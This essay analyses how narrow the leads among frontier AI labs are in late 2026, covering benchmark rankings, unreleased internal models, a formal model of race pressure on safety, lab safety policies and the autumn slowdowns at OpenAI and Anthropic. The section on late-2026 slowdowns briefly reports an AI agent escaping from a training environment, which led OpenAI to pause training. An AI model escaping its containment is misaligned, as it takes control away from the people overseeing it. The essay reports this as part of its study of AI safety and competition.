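The two methods roughly agree for Meta and xAI, at about six months. They differ for Anthropic because a single release can raise the record by several points. GPT-5.5 Pro reached Fable 5's level 47 days before Fable 5 came out, but the remaining gap in points corresponded to only a week.

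These estimates can change abruptly. The day before Meta released Muse Spark, its best model was Llama 4 Maverick, whose score OpenAI had passed 19 months earlier. The release reduced Meta's lag to about four months. In February, xAI released Grok 4.20, which scored at a level OpenAI had reached ten weeks before. xAI's next model in the data, Grok 4.3 Beta, scored more than five points lower, so xAI fell further behind as the others improved.

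The figure for Anthropic may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI found that the strongest pattern in its benchmark results was general capability, and the second strongest distinguished Claude models from the rest. Combining all the benchmarks into one number can hide strengths of that kind. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Fable 5.1 five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on its Intelligence Index, while GPT-6 Astra held the record on the ECI. The ECI may understate Claude's capabilities, or Artificial Analysis's choice of tests may favor Claude, so a lag of a few weeks on one index is weak evidence about which company is ahead.

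Converting points into months is also a poor way to predict how long a lead will last. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI reported a record ECI score of 174 for it in its newsletter of 11 November. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, a five-point lead equals a little over four months. At the faster pace of 2026, when the record rose from about 161 in April to 174 in November, it equals between two and three months. But on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

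OpenAI must have been developing GPT-6.2 Astra long before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, since it clearly did not do several months of work in eight days. The five points therefore measured only Anthropic's lead over the models OpenAI had already released.

### The standings at the end of November 2026

| Ranking | Date | First place | Best model from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1,527 | Muse Wonder (Meta), 1,512 |
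| ECI | 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), roughly tied |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), about 62 |

Google led Arena, while Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index and at most tied for first on the ECI. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra above Gemini 4 Carbon (60 points) and Opus 5.5 (59 points).

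Google had also led that index, for less than three weeks. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index's fifth version with Opus 5.5 first at 58 and GPT-6 Astra second at 57. A day later it announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Google's model had taken first place with 59, although only selected users could try it at that point. A one-point lead on this index is fragile, since Opus 5.5's score rose from 58 to 59 between the October and November reports.

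The disagreement between Arena and the Artificial Analysis index is much larger than that. In late October Gemini 4 Argon was first on Arena but scored 50 on the index, eight points below Opus 5.5. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and a general category of factual knowledge and reasoning. Many of its tests require a model to finish a long task, such as a change to a software project that the project's maintainer would accept. Arena, by contrast, introduces its text ranking with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?"

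Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 18 points between Opus 4.6 in February and Fable 5.2 in November, more than a year of progress at the usual pace. On Arena, however, Fable 5.2 had 1,502 points on 22 November, one fewer than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's improvements over those nine months barely affected which answers people preferred in ordinary conversations.

Even within Arena, rankings vary with the task. In June Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks using signs of success or failure, such as whether users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt. According to 杨, Fable 5.2 ranked first there in November, Gemini 4 Carbon fourth and Argon 11th.

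OpenAI led a newer benchmark, GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis built from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 26 November but rated it poor at software engineering.

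## What labs and commentators conclude from thin leads, 2025 to 2026

Labs and commentators mostly agree that leads in AI are short. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (excerpted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Labs and commentators disagree about whether leads will stay short, and about whether close competition makes the companies less careful.

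### Why rivals catch up

The leading labs have similar staff, computing power and methods. They recruit from the same pool of researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and OpenAI about $750 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*. In *Living One Model Ahead*, the newsletter writer Liberty (2026) argues that AI techniques spread between companies much faster than chip-manufacturing know-how. A company that has fallen behind can also buy the leader's model, and Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

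Similar resources don't guarantee a quick recovery. Google developed much of the technology behind language models and has more money than most of its rivals, yet in August Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that it had fallen behind again. He suspected that internal politics and a lack of focus were the cause. Google ranked first on Arena by the end of September.

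In April 2026 Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described an industry whose leaders change every few months, and reported that many insiders were betting on several labs to win. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant lab would be the bigger worry. That investor profits if both companies succeed, but customers were acting on a similar view, and several large companies avoided long commitments to one model so that they could switch. Winning here means building a successful business, which doesn't require the best model, so several labs could win even if one of them stayed ahead technically for years.

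### Unreleased models

The best evidence against the view that leads are short comes from models that the public rankings leave out. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected organizations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch's list of leading models for that spring includes no Mythos model and has OpenAI in first place throughout.

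OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing it in September. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote on 5 September that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available." He said it had made his colleagues so productive that they brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was promoting a new product, and the plans were for launches at a developer conference, so his remark is weak evidence about the speed of research. But three days later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and credited a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra." OpenAI was therefore already using a stronger model internally within days of releasing Astra.

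Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, a 24 November Axios report with more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and that some people at both labs were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If they did, first place on Arena would go to the best model that a company was willing to release, and the ranking would be much weaker evidence of which company was ahead.

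OpenAI's hidden lead can be estimated from a chart the company published in November. The chart shows its models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Parekh read values of about 0.87 for GPT-5.3 Codex, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex in early February and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the score fell by 0.11 in a little over nine months. At that pace, the further drop of 0.03 to the unreleased model would take about two and a half months. The estimate is rough because Parekh read the values off a chart and log-perplexity misses gains from reasoning.

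Those two and a half months are OpenAI's lead over its own public model. They are not a lead over Anthropic, because Anthropic has something similar. Mills notes that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If both labs are a few months ahead of their own public models, they may be level with each other. It is less clear what Google, Meta and xAI have internally, so Anthropic and OpenAI may be further ahead of those three than the rankings suggest.

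### Whether a small lead can grow

An unreleased model matters more if it helps to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help develop its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Liberty asks whether a private lead then grows faster than knowledge of it spreads to rivals. If it does, releasing the model won't close the gap, because the lab will already be using a better one.

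Self-improvement by itself can widen a lead in points without changing the lead in time. Suppose that two labs follow the same path, one of them three months behind, and that better models speed up research equally for both. At 14 ECI points a year, the leader is 3.5 points ahead. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the leader will be 7 points ahead, but the follower will still reach each level three months later.

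For the lead in time to grow, the leader needs an advantage that the follower won't have when it reaches the same level, such as more computing power paid for by early revenue. The follower has an advantage the leader lacked, because it can study or buy the leader's released models. Withholding a model removes part of that advantage, so Sottiaux's remark about Astra is plausible, though it doesn't establish how large the benefit was.

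Early access to its own model may help a lab more than the number of days suggests. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of such a wait with a forecasting model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days because the lost time accumulates over successive models. The length of the delay depends on how much AI speeds up research in the forecast, and nobody has yet measured that speedup well.

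### A model of race pressure

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard formal argument that close rivals endanger safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for weaker capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

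Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level slightly below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, and staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader chooses this level in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1, because the second team would gain by overtaking if the leader were any safer.

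With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. Overtaking would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as staying behind (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. If the gap were only 0.1, the leader would choose a safety of 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader could choose complete safety and still stay ahead.

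Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make a disaster more likely. The table applies their formulas to teams with maximum enmity. It assumes that capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the advantage a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
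| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability can't tell whether taking a risk would change the result, and with two teams the risk isn't worth taking. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are safer. When teams know everyone's capability, even a strong leader takes risks if the second team is close. However, when enmity is low and capability counts for little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

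Public rankings show labs how close their rivals are, so in this model they could add to the danger, while unreleased AI systems would make rivals' positions less certain. Applying the percentages to real labs would be a mistake, though, because the model has one race with one winner, whereas labs release new systems every few weeks and several of them make money. The model also leaves out lawsuits, regulation and customers who would leave after an accident. Still, it gives a reason to expect race pressure when the prize is large and the gap is small. Finding out whether that pressure has changed what labs do requires looking at particular decisions.

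### Decisions under competition

OpenAI's "code red" is the clearest case of a lab changing its plans because of a rival. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization. According to press reports of the memo, OpenAI postponed commercial projects: advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

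Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and regained first place on the ECI the same day. The Verge had reported that OpenAI moved the release forward from later in December because of competition. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the company had worked on the model for many months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week. The change in priorities is well documented, but whether OpenAI hurried the release is disputed. Even if The Verge was right, it doesn't follow that OpenAI shortened its safety tests.

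Labs have planned for such pressure in their written safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, warned that Google's adoption of its measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

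Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to pause training whenever its safeguards weren't ready. The new version linked a delay to two conditions, that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A thin lead matters under such a rule because a company that is level with its rivals does not have to pause. These clauses permit a lab to respond to competitors, but they are not evidence that any lab has already lowered a safeguard for that reason.

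Employees say the pressure is real. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would put profits above safety. The signatories and sources know the companies well, but they described incentives and fears, and did not identify a safeguard that a lab had dropped.

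When OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in the summer of 2026, Siegler suggested several possible reasons. The labs may have wanted to keep competitors out, control spending before going public, or save scarce computing power, or they may have been truly alarmed by their models. He did not claim to know which reason was right.

### The slowdowns of late 2026

Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 are hard to explain by race pressure alone. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company described the pause as having "a real competitive cost". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The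 company wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes it the better test. Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI on the ECI at the time, so it delayed without the lead that its February policy had made a condition. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as a further experiment, Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable during the 14 days after training it.

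Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" amount to give up in so close a race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland expected the 14-day wait to matter more, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration.

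Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A company could fall six weeks behind in releasing its next model and still hardly change the date at which AI becomes dangerous. But if research continues, the delay probably also sets Anthropic back less than six weeks relative to its competitors. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would spend the time refining them. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose such a deception. The first suggestion is a guess, and the transfer of more than 100 people is evidence against it.

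The philosophical objection to Anthropic's approach is that the company tries both to lead the race and to restrain it. Amodei argues that a careful leader can pull others toward better practices, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing pushes other labs to race, and that a company in second place could also set a good example. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can set an example from behind, but says the effect is weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the steps Anthropic is willing to take are far too small. He compares them to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

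The delay shows that a lab in a close race can still choose to be somewhat cautious. It is much weaker evidence that a lab would accept a delay long enough to put it clearly behind.

### Whether close rivals can agree

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that without common rules, cautious labs would fall behind. It did not ask for an end to competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

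Armstrong and colleagues' model only partly supports the idea that close rivals should find agreement easy because none would give up a large lead. The table again uses an enmity of 0.5 and compares the equilibrium with an agreement under which both teams choose complete safety.

| Gap | Value to leader and second team without agreement | Value to leader and second team with agreement | Value to second team if it breaks the agreement |
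|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 and 0.05 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.20 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both teams gain more from an agreement when they are close, because they would run larger risks without one. But the second team then also gains more by breaking it, since a small cut in safety is enough to win. At maximum enmity, the second team gains nothing from the agreement. Close rivals therefore have good reason to sign, but each needs a way to check that the others comply.

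Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not yet name a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty. It suggests perplexity as a common measure, but Parekh explains that each lab calculates perplexity on its own data, so the numbers aren't directly comparable between companies. Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination between labs are legally difficult and will need government support.

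Amodei estimates that Chinese labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, which limits how long American labs could agree to slow down without losing their lead. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows, and so would require an agreement with China.

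Anthropic has started to address the problem of checking by giving outside evaluators access much like that of employees. These evaluators could see unreleased models and training methods, which public rankings don't cover. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information applies here too, because evaluators could make the race more dangerous by telling rivals about a lab's capabilities. They could avoid much of that risk by reporting whether the lab had kept its commitments without revealing how far ahead it was.
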